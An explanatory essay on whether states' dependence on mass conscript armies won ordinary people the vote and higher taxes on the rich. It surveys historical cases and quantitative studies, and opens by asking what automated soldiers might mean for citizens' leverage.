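# Mass armies and the vote: do citizens lose political leverage when soldiers are automated?

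## Why would a state's need for soldiers give citizens political power?

A mass army is an army that draws in a large part of a country's adult population, usually through conscription, which is compulsory military service for citizens with little or no pay. France raised the first modern one in 1793, several other European states copied it, and the two world wars took it to its greatest extent. During those wars, and more often just after them, many countries also widened the franchise, the legal right to vote. The economists Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, list universal suffrage in Austria and Sweden in 1918, in Germany and the Netherlands in 1919, and in France and Italy in 1946. (Sweden and the Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War, an early hint that the pattern is not a simple one.)

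Some sociologists, historians and economists have argued that the timing is no coincidence, because rulers needed ordinary people to fight. This gave ordinary people leverage, meaning the ability to win concessions from rulers by withholding something they need. The concessions included votes and, in some accounts, land, pensions or heavier taxes on the rich.

The argument concerns the past, but it bears on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. If citizens won the vote because the state needed them as soldiers, a state that no longer needs them may owe them less. The historical claim alone does not establish this, though. Voting rights that began as a reward for military service might well outlast it. The vote might also have had another cause, such as industrial growth, which replacing soldiers would leave in place.

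### Rowers, hoplites and Weber

An early statement of this idea appears in a hostile treatise on the Athenian constitution, now usually called *The Old Oligarch*. Its date is uncertain, but Cambridge University Press's *The Old Oligarch* (2012) gives the consensus as after 446 and probably before 424 BC. The anonymous Athenian who wrote it disapproved of rule by the poor, but he conceded that it seemed right for any citizen to be able to hold office and speak in the assembly, because the poor rowed and steered the warships that had made Athens powerful. The size of the crews supports his military point. A trireme, the main warship of the period, carried 200 men, 170 of them rowers, according to the historian Kurt Raaflaub in *Archaic and Classical Greece*. A hundred triremes needed 20,000 men, far more than the wealthy families could supply.

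Aristotle drew a general link between a state's form of government and the kind of forces it relied on. He thought that country suited to cavalry tends towards oligarchy, because only the rich can keep horses, while light troops and navies favour democracy. He also wrote that as Greek states grew and came to rely on infantry, more men gained political rights. Modern scholars developed that remark into the theory of a "hoplite revolution". Hoplites were heavy infantry who fought shoulder to shoulder behind large round shields. According to the theory, free farmers who could afford the equipment became indispensable in battle between about 750 and 650 BC, and then gained a share in government.

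The German sociologist Max Weber made the boldest version of this argument in lectures published after his death as *General Economic History*. He held that the basis of democratization is "everywhere purely military in character". Disciplined infantry beat aristocratic champions who fought as individuals, Weber argued, so a city that wanted to win had to arm commoners, who gained political power as a result. He was discussing the cities of antiquity and the Middle Ages, however, and he immediately added that money also played a part. He also described an exception. Rome followed a similar course after the invasions of the Cimbri and Teutones, but its soldiers did not gain citizenship by it, and the result was a professional army under a commander.

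Weber thought it mattered greatly who owned the weapons. A Greek farmer brought his own shield and spear, whereas in Egypt or Babylonia the king equipped the troops, and Weber argued that self-governing communities of citizens never matured there. His argument is hard to apply to the twentieth century, because a conscript of 1914 carried a rifle that belonged to the state and that he could not take home. Whatever leverage he had must have come mainly from the state's need for his effort.

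The Greek evidence for Weber's claim has also weakened since his day. Konijnendijk and Echeverría (2023) place his account within a consensus, reached by German scholars around 1900, that new ways of fighting had ended aristocratic rule in early Greece. Raaflaub rejects that sequence. The *Iliad* already describes massed fighting many times, and the hoplite's shield, which appears in tombs from about 725 BC, has a grip and shape that make sense only for men already fighting in close formation. In Raaflaub's account, the farmers were landowners, soldiers and assembly members from the beginning, and they usually gained formal rights later because feuding aristocrats had brought their cities to a social crisis. He allows exceptions. Sparta lived under permanent threat from the people it had enslaved, and fifth-century Athens depended on its citizen fighters year after year. In such places military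 need does seem to have driven political change, though he doubts that the fleet led directly to democracy even at Athens. This narrows Weber's "everywhere" to states that constantly needed fighters.

### Andreski's military participation ratio

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski built a general theory on this idea in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He wanted to explain stratification, which includes inequality of status, wealth and political rights, so the franchise was only one part of his subject. His evidence ranged from China and Byzantium to medieval Poland, and most of it came from places where nobody voted.

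Stanislav Andreski held that the one irreducible form of power is "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence" (quoted in *Stanislav Andreski*, a 2005 summary of his book on the blog Liberty and Power). On this view, wealth is derivative, because whoever commands force can take it. The shape of a society therefore depends on how many of its people share in that ability, which Andreski measured by the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses for military purposes. When a few mounted specialists can win wars, the ratio is low, and the few can live off everyone else. But when victory takes large numbers, the privileged need the reasonably willing cooperation of people they would otherwise exploit. In a passage from his 1968 edition that Ticchi and Vindigni quote, Andreski thought the "passive resistance of the masses" most dangerous to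 a ruling group when the state was fighting for survival. A high ratio should therefore make a society less hierarchical.

Statistical studies use a narrower figure, the mobilization rate, which divides the size of the armed forces by total population. Our World in Data's *Military personnel as a share of total population* (2026) gives it for 1816 to 2022. The rate leaves out munitions workers, whom a broad reading of Andreski's term would count. It also differs from the totals that historians often cite. The 6.2 million men Britain mobilized between 1914 and 1918, about 13 percent of its people, include everyone who served at some point in the war, and the army was smaller in any single year.

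Besides the participation ratio, Andreski named the "facility of suppression", which is how easily those with arms can subdue those without. A crowd with farm tools has some chance against men with spears and almost none against machine guns. The easier suppression is, the more inequality rulers can maintain. The participation ratio captures how much rulers need the population, and the facility of suppression captures how little they have to fear it. Rulers can come to need the population more even as they have less to fear from it, because an army may enlist millions while its weapons and organization make unarmed people easier to subdue. Andreski also discussed other influences, including how soldiers get their equipment and pay, and the general standard of living.

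Andreski's theory was about social stratification in general, so it covers gains other than the vote, such as those in Prussia. After Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, the Prussian government introduced conscription and abolished serfdom in the same years. Andreski read the abolition of serfdom as a concession that conscription required, since the loyalty of the lower classes now counted. Peasants gained personal freedom and land, but not control of the government. A study that looked only at voting rights would therefore count Prussia as evidence against his theory, whereas Andreski would have counted it as support.

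He was gloomy about the future. In the passage that Liberty and Power quotes from the 1954 book, he thought that better transport and communications, together with the "increasing preponderance of organized armed forces over the unarmed population", would make it "fairly easy" to keep down the population of the whole world. He doubted that even a country with the liberal traditions of the United States would keep to them if it came to dominate the globe. Mass conscription was still normal when he wrote this, but on his theory large armies did not guarantee citizens political power. He expected broad mobilization and growing stratification to go together, presumably because ease of suppression can outweigh military participation.

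### Payment or fear

An army of citizens might win the vote in two ways. According to the exchange argument, rulers grant rights in return for military service. According to the armed-threat argument, they grant rights because they fear the people they have armed, trained and assembled. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) sets out what we should expect to see if each argument is right.

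According to the exchange argument, conscription is a tax levied in labour. A government can raise money and hire soldiers at market wages, or it can compel them to serve for almost nothing. People will accept compulsion as legitimate only if they have a say in making the law. The vote suits this bargain because a government can extend it to exactly the group it drafts. During the American Civil War, foreigners who declared that they intended to become citizens received the vote and became liable to conscription. If this argument is right, conscription should lead to votes for men, but not particularly to other democratic reforms, and the effect should be strongest during a war, when conscripts' lives are at risk.

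The threat of armed revolt should bring broader political changes, and slightly later. Rulers who fear revolution may have to introduce elections where there were none, or end a monarch's control over who forms the government. The danger peaks between the ceasefire and the end of demobilization. Before the ceasefire, troops who abandoned their posts to overthrow their own rulers would probably be defenceless against the foreign army. Researchers could, in principle, test this prediction about timing.

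States can also reward military service with benefits other than the vote. Ingesson and colleagues point to American pensions for Civil War veterans and to the benefits that the G.I. Bill gave veterans after 1945. Others have argued that the rich should pay more tax to offset an unfair burden that the state has placed on other people. Two groups could serve in equal numbers and still receive very different rewards. Yagil Levy, who studies the exchange of military sacrifice for rights, explains this through "convertibility", the ability of a group to turn the power it acquires in the army into rewards in civilian life. In his account, convertibility depends on how militarized a society is, and Andreski's participation ratio is only one of five variables.

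### Why a vote and not money?

The exchange argument is incomplete, because rulers who want soldiers to fight could promise them cash or pensions instead of the vote and keep political power for themselves. Ticchi and Vindigni built a mathematical model to study why rulers would grant the vote anyway.

In the model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority, and only the majority serves in the army. The country is always either at war, in the uneasy peace that follows every war, or in a settled peace, when a new war is less likely. It wins a war only if enough conscripts fight hard. If it loses, the conqueror takes a fixed share of everyone's income forever.

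Fighting hard costs each conscript an amount c, in danger and exhaustion. If he shirks, his superiors catch him with probability p, and a man they catch loses all future payments from the government. Call the value of those future benefits B. Because they lie in the future he marks them down by a discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1. Shirking saves him c and exposes him to an expected loss of β × p × B, so he fights only if

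β × p × B ≥ c

Money he receives during the war itself drops out of the comparison, since he gets it whether he fights or not.

As an invented example, let β be 0.9, p be 0.5 and c be 9. The benefits at stake must then be worth at least 20, because 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 9. If the elite promises payments but soldiers doubt the promise and value it at only 12, their expected loss from shirking is 5.4, which is less than 9, so they shirk. If the vote would secure them benefits worth 25, the expected loss is 11.25 and they fight. If officers caught every shirker, benefits worth 10 would be enough, so soldiers would fight even for the promise they value at 12.

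Soldiers heavily discount the elite's word because, in the model, they can punish a broken promise only by refusing to fight in the next war. That threat is serious just after a war, because another may come soon. After a long peace it is remote, and the elite is tempted to stop paying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the elite would lose 100 if defeated and 30 by keeping its promise. If the chance of a war soon enough to matter is one half, breaking the promise carries an expected loss of 50, so the elite keeps it. If the chance falls to one in ten, the expected loss is 10, and the elite defaults. A promise of money is therefore credible only if the elite would keep it even after a long peace, whereas a promise of the vote has to be kept only just after a war, because once the elite has handed over power, the majority sets taxes for itself from then on. Ticchi and Vindigni stress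 that the argument depends on the risk of war differing from one period of peace to another. If war were equally likely in every year of peace, any elite that could credibly promise the vote could also credibly promise the money, and it would prefer to pay.

The same reasoning implies that a moderate foreign threat favours democracy, which is the model's least obvious result. If the elite would lose little in a defeat, it has no reason to keep promises to soldiers and makes none. If defeat would be catastrophic, fear of losing the next war makes the elite keep its promises even in peacetime, so it can buy loyalty with money and keep power. Between these extremes, the elite needs soldiers but can't convince them that it will pay, so it offers them the vote. This result also requires that soldiers demand a large reward for fighting. If a modest reward is enough, the elite can always promise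 it credibly and doesn't need to extend the vote.

Ticchi and Vindigni treat Germany as the case of extreme threat. Germany was exposed on several sides, and it introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889 while a weighted voting system kept the wealthy in control of Prussia and, through Prussia, the empire. Britain and the United States, which were protected by the sea, extended the vote. The pattern is suggestive, but nobody measured the threat independently of the outcome, and France is hard to reconcile with it. France returned to universal conscription in 1875, shortly after losing a war to Prussia and with the same dangerous neighbour still across the border, yet it became a democracy at about the same time.

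The model also makes it harder to use timing to tell the two explanations apart. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a country cannot change its institutions in the middle of a war, so the elite promises the vote during the fighting and delivers it just afterwards, when reform should also come if the armed-threat argument is right. Germany fits both explanations. In 1917 the Kaiser promised that equal suffrage would follow the war, and democracy came in 1919, after defeat and under a threat of revolution that Ticchi and Vindigni themselves call serious.

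The model also assumes that a soldier fights because he personally will lose something if his officers catch him shirking. But a government that enfranchises a whole class enfranchises its shirkers too, so the vote motivates him only if it protects payments that the state can withhold from individuals. The model leaves out the possibility that a soldier expects all his comrades to shirk, in which case he has no reason to fight either. It also applies only to mass armies, and Ticchi and Vindigni say they expect no such effect from wars fought by professional volunteers. They do count the work of women who replaced conscripted men in the factories as military effort, which lets them extend the argument to women's suffrage, whereas Ingesson and colleagues tie the exchange to men because states have rarely conscripted women.

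Finally, Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite that has given up power cannot recover it, by a coup or any other means, and that only a foreign conqueror can take it from the voters. They need this assumption because if the elite could cancel the vote in peacetime, granting it would be no more credible than promising money. But the assumption also means that citizens in the model keep their power through every settled peace, whether or not anyone still needs them to fight.

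## Did conscription and mass war win people the vote?

Britain comes closest to the pattern the exchange argument predicts. It introduced general conscription only in 1916, and two years later the Representation of the People Act abolished the property requirements for male voters. According to the London Review of Books' *Rise Up, Women! The Remarkable Lives of the Suffragettes*, the legislation began as a change to the residency rules so that soldiers could vote. David Lloyd George, then prime minister, later wrote that conscription had made the country aware of an injustice, because "millions of men were forced to risk their lives" for a policy they had no part in making. His home secretary, George Cave, gave Parliament a different reason in a speech that Ingesson and colleagues quote alongside Lloyd George's remark. Cave said the war had brought the classes together and ended the feeling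 that once kept so many people from voting, which sounds more like solidarity than an exchange for military service. Reform also began before the war. The economists Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, trace the process back to a bill of 1912.

In the United States, Congress lowered the draft age to 18 in 1942, when the voting age was 21, and campaigners took up the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". The Twenty-sixth Amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, while the draft was still running. The connection with conscription is hard to deny, but the reform took 29 years and a third major war. It also gave the vote to women of the same age, whom the government had never drafted.

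Prussia fits the exchange argument badly. It made conscription permanent in 1814, but its men then served for a century without gaining an equal vote in Prussian elections. From 1849 to 1918, it sorted voters into three classes by the taxes they paid. Each class chose the same number of electors, so a few rich men carried as much weight as the poor majority. Yet in 1871, just after the war with France, Bismarck gave men throughout the new German Empire an equal vote for its parliament, as he had done in northern Germany in 1867. Ingesson and colleagues count this in favour of the exchange argument. But the imperial parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, so Germany's rulers gave up less power by granting equal suffrage than Britain's would have.

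Japan introduced conscription in 1873 but did not give all men over 25 the vote until 1925. In between, it fought China and Russia with conscripts, most of whom could not vote. The reform came in peacetime. In the same year, parliament passed the Peace Preservation Law against communists and other radicals, which suggests that politicians were worried about unrest at home.

### A test across countries

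To go beyond individual cases, Ingesson and colleagues combined several datasets covering 1817 to about 2000. The conscription data come from the political scientist Nathan Toronto, who coded whether each country relied mainly on compulsion to recruit soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues checked thirteen countries themselves and mostly agreed with his coding, though the exact year conscription began was sometimes a matter of judgement. The dates of suffrage reforms come from Adam Przeworski and his collaborators. A conflict counts as a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in twelve months.

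The data contain 9,480 country-years, each covering one country in one year. Dropping every year in which all men could already vote left 1,371. In those years, countries extended the vote to new economic classes of men 47 times, first in Portugal in 1834 and last in Brazil in 1985. The test does not include the American amendment of 1971, because it changed the voting age and because the United States had, on paper, given all men the vote before the data begin.

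Ingesson and colleagues then estimated how conscription and war changed the odds that a country would extend the vote in a given year. They controlled for income per head, economic growth, urbanization, the share of farmland in family farms (a measure of rural inequality) and the share of government revenue from oil and minerals, since a government with plenty of oil money may not need its citizens' cooperation. They also controlled for the number of earlier reforms and the time since the last one. They measured each influence a year before the outcome to reduce the risk of mistaking an effect of reform for its cause.

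Conscription on its own made no detectable difference to whether a country extended the vote to more men, but conscription combined with war made a large difference. In the model, a country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending the vote in a given year, whether it was at war or at peace. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime, a difference too small to distinguish from luck, and 11.9 percent in wartime, about eight times the chance without conscription.

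A link between conscription and voting rights could instead reflect which states choose to conscript. Ingesson and colleagues report that Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found democracies less likely than autocracies to introduce a draft. *Determinants of Military Conscription*, the 2016 paper, notes that Kant would have expected democracies to conscript more, since a draft spreads the burden of service. If anything, the pattern they found would tend to hide a link between conscription and voting rights.

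The estimate is large but imprecise. Data on the controls are missing for many countries and years, so the full model uses only 837 country-years. Extensions occurred in about 3 percent of them, which leaves roughly 25 reforms instead of 47. Conscription was in force in 87 percent of these country-years, so there can have been very few years of war without it to compare. The coefficient on the combination of war and conscription is 2.00, with a standard error of 0.96. This means the combination multiplies the odds of reform by about 7, beyond the separate effects of war and conscription. The 95 percent confidence interval for that multiplier runs from 1.1 to almost 50. The result held up when Ingesson and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between countries, and when they looked only at conscription introduced in the previous five years. This is fair evidence that the effect exists,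 but it gives little indication of its size.

Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription affected male suffrage in wartime, and they conclude that the exchange argument explains this better than the armed-threat argument. The armed-threat argument predicts a link between conscription and transitions to democracy just after a war. The researchers found no such link, either then or in general, in 6,317 country-years that began under authoritarian rule.

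That negative result is weaker than it looks, because wars ended in only about 2 percent of the years, which leaves few cases to test. With the controls included, the estimated extra effect of conscription at the end of a war is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a twelvefold fall in the odds of democratization to a twelvefold rise. The main model also measures war a year before the outcome, so a reform in the year after a ceasefire can count as a wartime reform. Ingesson and colleagues reran the model with war and reform in the same year, and the result held. Britain's act also fits their account, since it became law nine months before the armistice.

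Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscription protects democracies from coups, although General George Marshall had called the citizen-soldier "the guarantee" against schemers who might misuse a standing army. Argentina had conscription for most of the twentieth century, and its armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Conscripts also took part in Chile's 1973 coup. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts find it hard to coordinate a refusal, and that short service leaves military expertise with the professional officers. Difficulty coordinating would also limit soldiers' political leverage, since refusing to serve is effective only if many soldiers do it together.

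Stephan Pfaffenzeller had used the same conscription data in a 2010 article, *Conscription and Democracy*, and concluded that conscription affected neither democracy nor its stability. Ingesson and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to method, since he mostly compared countries with one another while they also followed each country over time. They also examined the franchise separately from democracy as a whole, on which their findings agree with his.

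The scale of a war may matter too. Rousseau, in *War and Rights*, studied Europe from 1900 to 1950 and the world from 1893 to 2011, and found that war reduces citizens' rights at first but expands them as it grows longer and larger. This roughly fits the idea that governments make concessions when they run short of willing recruits.

### Fear of revolution

Rulers may instead have extended the vote to head off a revolution, whether or not they needed soldiers. Aidt and Jensen tested this idea on Europe between 1820 and 1938. Their theory, which builds on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, treats reform as one of two ways to survive unrest. The elite can repress its opponents at a cost σ, or it can share power and accept a lower income in every later year. If it earns A a year under autocracy and D under democracy, and β is again the discount factor, it prefers reform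 to repression when

σ > (A − D) / (1 − β)

If the elite would lose 2 a year under democracy and β is 0.9 (both numbers are invented), its total loss is worth 20, so it gives way only if it would lose more than that through repression. A low σ corresponds to a high "facility of suppression" in Andreski's terms.

Fear is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen used revolutions in other countries as a substitute. News of an uprising abroad can encourage people at home and alarm their rulers. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king made concessions to a crowd outside his palace after revolution had spread across central Europe. In twelve western European countries, each additional revolutionary event elsewhere was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a major suffrage reform that year. The effect was stronger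 in countries closer to the revolution. It barely changed when Aidt and Jensen left out the years after 1913, so the upheavals around the First World War don't explain it. Some unmeasured influence could still have made countries ready for reform just as revolutions broke out nearby. Aidt and Jensen calculate that such influences would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole effect on the size of the electorate.

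Aidt and Jensen's findings on war are mixed. War was associated with a rise of 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points in the share of men who could vote, but it did not help predict when major reforms happened. They included war mainly to separate its effects from those of revolution, and they did not record which countries had conscription. Ingesson and colleagues did not control for revolutions abroad. Neither study therefore directly tests conscription against revolution abroad as an explanation for the spread of the vote.

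The effects of war and of the fear of revolution are hard to separate around 1918. The Russian Revolution grew out of the war, and mutinous soldiers helped to bring down the tsar, much as the armed-threat argument would predict. Aidt and Jensen cite the political scientist Kurt Weyland, who argues that fear of Bolshevism led to suffrage reforms in Britain, Sweden, Germany and Finland between 1917 and 1919. Sweden was neutral, so its reform is hard to explain as a reward for fighting. In 1830 and 1848, rulers faced crowds in the streets rather than demobilized armies, which shows that people whom no state had armed or trained could frighten a government into reform.

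### Women's suffrage as a test

Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought an external war were more than twice as likely as others to enfranchise women in the period afterwards, even allowing for other common explanations. States rarely conscripted women, so this finding would be hard to explain if rulers gave votes only in return for compulsory service.

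Ingesson and colleagues found no effect of conscription on women's suffrage, but this doesn't contradict Hicks, who studied war and not the draft. They also counted only reforms that enfranchised women separately, so they left out laws like Britain's of 1918, which extended the vote to men and women together. Ingesson and colleagues take the lack of an effect on women as reassurance that their result for men is not a by-product of general wartime enthusiasm for reform. Hicks's finding makes this less reassuring, because it suggests that war encouraged reform even for people the state had not drafted.

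Military service sometimes won women the vote. In 1917, when Canada's government needed conscripts but the draft was unpopular, the Military Voters Act gave the vote to everyone serving in the armed forces, including female nurses.

Civilian war work may have done for women what fighting did for men, as Ticchi and Vindigni assume. British politicians cited women's work as their reason for coming round to women's suffrage. But the 1918 act gave the vote only to women over thirty who met a householder qualification or whose husbands did, about 8.4 million women compared with 12.9 million men. As the London Review of Books points out, this excluded the young women whose work the politicians were praising. They did not get the vote until 1928. If the vote was a reward for war work, it left out many of the women who had earned it. The historian Jo Vellacott, whose work Reviews in History discusses,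 thinks that women's suffrage was only a matter of time and that campaigners could have won better terms in 1918.

More detailed evidence comes from Germany, where Boelmann and Stapper (2026), in *Missing Men and Women's Demand for Political Representation*, traced local women's suffrage clubs across 1,048 counties from 1912 to 1918. A wartime truce between the political parties discouraged campaigning, and the number of counties with a club fell from 108 to 85. Boelmann and Stapper compared the quarter of counties where the ratio of women to men rose most between 1910 and 1916 with the quarter where it rose least, and found that the absence of men raised the chance of a county having a club during the war by 3.8 percentage points. This is a large increase, since only about 10 percent of counties had a club beforehand.

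Paid work explains little of this. The effect was slightly larger where female employment had risen most, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The whole effect came from counties with a branch of the National Women's Service, in which middle-class women organized war relief alongside local officials. Experience of public leadership seems to have done more than factory work to keep women campaigning. The result is somewhat fragile, because the estimate fell to 2.5 points and was no longer statistically significant when Boelmann and Stapper left out the counties that Germany lost after the war.

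They also measured women's demand for the vote, not men's reasons for granting it. Some women had hoped their service would earn them political rights. But the vote came in November 1918 from the Council of People's Deputies, a revolutionary government that took power as the old empire collapsed. Historians disagree about whether the Social Democrats granted it because they expected to gain from women's votes or because the women's movements had forced them to act. War work may help to explain why the campaign survived, but it does not explain well the pattern Hicks found across countries. Hicks's evidence points to national unity, ideological fervour and governments' concern for their standing abroad. The first is close to the reason Cave gave Parliament.

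### Why some groups gained more than others

About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass believed that they would prove their worth to the nation, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Close Ranks*. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. But by the early twentieth century, Southern states had taken the vote away from most of their Black citizens through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. These states continued to deny them the vote while Black Americans served in two world wars, and Congress did not effectively stop this until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. This reversal could not happen in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, where an elite that has granted the vote cannot take it back.

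African Americans used military service as leverage in 1948. Phillips (2014), in *War! What Is It Good For?*, credits their long campaign for "the right to fight" with forcing President Truman to order equal treatment in the armed forces. A few months earlier, the labour leader A. Philip Randolph had threatened to withhold service the government needed by organizing mass refusal of a segregated draft. Truman also wanted Black votes in northern cities that autumn, so it is difficult to say how much the threat achieved. The order dealt with conditions in the forces and did not change Southern voting laws.

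Krebs, in *Fighting for Rights*, compares African Americans with Arab citizens of Israel to ask when military service helps a minority win full citizenship. Arab citizens of Israel already had the vote, so their dispute was about equal treatment more broadly. Israel has conscripted men from the Druze, a small Arabic-speaking religious minority, since 1956, but does not conscript Muslim or Christian Arabs. Krebs argues that the Druze made headway because they signalled their intentions and framed their demands in a way that overcame the Jewish majority's insularity, while Muslim and Christian Arabs used other tactics and failed. On this account, service gives a minority an argument for equality, but the majority still has to accept it. The comparison cannot separate tactics from service, since the Druze differed from other Arab citizens in both. *The Druze in the Army* also reports that the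 Druze continued to face discrimination despite their service. It attributes this partly to Israel's definition as both a Jewish and a democratic state, under which most Israelis see citizenship primarily in ethnic terms.

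## Did mass armies make taxes fairer, and what changed when they shrank?

Taxes are a second test of whether mass armies won concessions for ordinary people. They may also be a better test than voting rights of what happens when armies shrink, because a government can cut a tax rate far more easily than it can take away the vote.

*Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage 2015), a presentation of the research behind their 2016 book of the same name, compares top income tax rates in twenty countries, mostly in Western Europe and North America, between 1800 and 2013. The top rate is the share of their last pound or dollar of income that people in the highest bracket owe in tax. Scheve and Stasavage conclude that governments came to tax the rich heavily because of the mass wars of the twentieth century, not because more people could vote.

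### What counts as a fair tax

People who want the rich to pay a higher rate usually appeal to ability to pay. A thousand pounds means less to a millionaire than to a clerk, so the millionaire can give up a larger share of income for the same sacrifice. Opponents reply that equal treatment requires the same rate for everyone, just as everyone has one vote. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the opening chapter of their book, that when these are the only two positions, the rich generally end up paying little more than anyone else.

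The compensatory argument is that higher taxes on the rich can make up for burdens the state has unfairly placed on others. It can break the deadlock over fair taxes by persuading even people who believe in equal treatment, because the tax corrects an inequality that the government created.

Mass war created two such inequalities. States conscripted labour but not capital, and the owners of capital profited from wartime demand. Even universal conscription spared many wealthy people, because they could get exemptions more easily and were more often too old to serve. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

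### Countries that mobilized and countries that did not

To test the argument, researchers need to separate mass wars from smaller ones. In a related study that used some of Scheve and Stasavage's data, Juliana Londoño Vélez counts a war as a mass mobilization if more than 2 percent of the population served in the military, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). The two world wars easily meet this standard, but the recent American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan do not.

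Before 1914, top income tax rates never exceeded 10 percent, Scheve said in an interview for Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. During the First World War and just after it, rates in mobilizing countries went above 70 percent. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, the legal scholar Daniel Hemel's review of Scheve's book, the average top rate in countries that mobilized rose from 4 percent in 1913 to 63 percent in 1920. That increase was 52 points larger than in countries that did not mobilize, where the average rose from 10 to 17 percent. Scheve's 10 percent ceiling must be approximate, since under a strict ceiling the second group could have averaged 10 percent only if every country in it charged exactly that.

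This comparison controls for anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the spread of new ideas about taxation, but not for other ways the warring countries differed, especially in their debts.

Scheve and Stasavage also divided the two centuries into five-year periods and estimated how mobilization affected the top rate in the period that followed. The effect was about 17 points when they allowed for fixed differences between countries, and about 15 when they instead allowed for each country's previous tax rate. In simplified form, the second estimate is

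top rate now = 0.79 × top rate five years ago + 15 × mobilization + other influences

where mobilization is 1 after a mass war and 0 otherwise. The figure of 0.79 means that tax rates change slowly. Of the 15 points that a war adds, about 12 would remain five years later and about 6 after twenty years. The estimates are well below 52 points partly because they also cover the Second World War, when rates started higher and countries that stayed out of the war raised theirs too.

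Universal male suffrage had no detectable effect on the top tax rate. In 1900, countries where all men could vote had lower top rates, on average, than countries where they could not. But elections seem to have mattered in combination with war. In the version of the analysis that allows for fixed differences between countries, mobilization raised the top rate by about 24 percentage points where elections were competitive and by about 1 point where they were not. In the other version, the effects were 16 and 11 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Citizens who already had some political power may have been better able to turn wartime sacrifice into taxes on the rich.

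British figures for all taxes combined suggest that more than a few people paid the high top rate in the First World War, and that taxes rose more for them than for everyone else. The top rate alone would not show either of these things. Between 1913 and 1918, taxes rose from 5.4 to 9.9 percent of income for someone earning £100 a year, and from 8.4 to 50.6 percent for someone earning £50,000.

Torregrosa-Hetland and Sabaté (2021), in *Income Taxes and Redistribution in the Early Twentieth Century*, estimated what people at every income level paid in Britain and the United States. In the First World War, income tax raised more money and fell more heavily on the rich. In the Second World War, it raised still more but became less progressive, because governments extended it to many people on low and middle incomes.

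### Fairness, revenue or bargaining power?

Scholars disagree more about why tax rates rose than about whether mobilization raised them. Scheve and Stasavage classified the main argument of each speech in the British parliamentary debates that mentioned income tax in 1909 and from 1914 to 1918. According to Hemel, compensatory arguments rose from less than 6 percent of claims about fairness before the war to 62 percent during it.

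The order of events in Canada also supports their case. Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July. In that autumn's election, the opposition Liberals objected that the government's policy "conscripts human life only", and the governing side promised to conscript wealth through taxation. But the argument may not have depended on conscription. In 1914, when Britain's army was still made up of volunteers, Lloyd George was already saying that men who could not risk their lives would not begrudge a fair share of their possessions.

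The reasons politicians gave for a tax in speeches may not be the reasons they adopted it. Hemel adds that the classification combines different claims. A speech counts as compensatory whether the speaker wanted to tax the rich because the poor were fighting, because businesses were profiting from the war, or because taxes on everyday goods already fell hardest on the poor. He also points out that conscripting young men would justify higher taxes on everyone who stayed at home, not only on the rich. War profits could explain why the rich in particular had to pay, but the published percentages do not separate speeches about profits from speeches about conscription.

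The reviewer in the libertarian Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich* accepts the link between mobilization and high taxes but not the explanation. He thinks the need for revenue and worries about inflation helped make high wartime taxes acceptable. Scheve and Stasavage had already rejected the revenue explanation. They argue that the countries in the worst financial trouble were not the ones that taxed the rich most, and that a shortage of money does not explain why governments taxed the very rich at a higher rate than the moderately rich. This is a good reply to the claim that revenue was the only motive, but revenue could still have been one of several.

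Hemel suggests another explanation, closer to the idea of leverage. The military technology of the time made infantry unusually valuable, and the poor and the middle class could supply far more of it than the rich. They may therefore have been able to demand more in return for fighting, which politicians then described in terms of fairness. He does not claim to know which explanation is right.

Neither account easily explains the decades after 1945. In the United States, the top rate stayed above 90 percent for more than ten years after the Korean War, then fell to 70 percent just as the government sent more troops to Vietnam. Scheve and Stasavage answer that war debts and veterans' benefits sustained compensatory arguments for a while, and that high taxes then persisted as the status quo even though the arguments for them had weakened. They concede that this does not explain exactly when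 rates came down.

Mobilization also had different effects in different countries. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found some evidence that mobilizing countries raised taxes on the rich much less if the war had badly damaged their capital, such as buildings and machinery. He argues that these countries worried more about having enough private money to rebuild, and he shows that West German politicians often made this argument after 1945. Scheve and Stasavage had noticed that undamaged countries did "just as much or more to tax the rich", but they used this as evidence against the idea that wartime destruction had weakened the rich politically. Haffert's finding is compatible with the compensatory argument, but it means that a strong need for investment could outweigh a strong claim to compensation.

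In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2021) conclude that mass war raises taxes on the rich only when elites lack the economic resources to prevent it. They studied up to 18 countries and votes on tax bills in the United States Senate.

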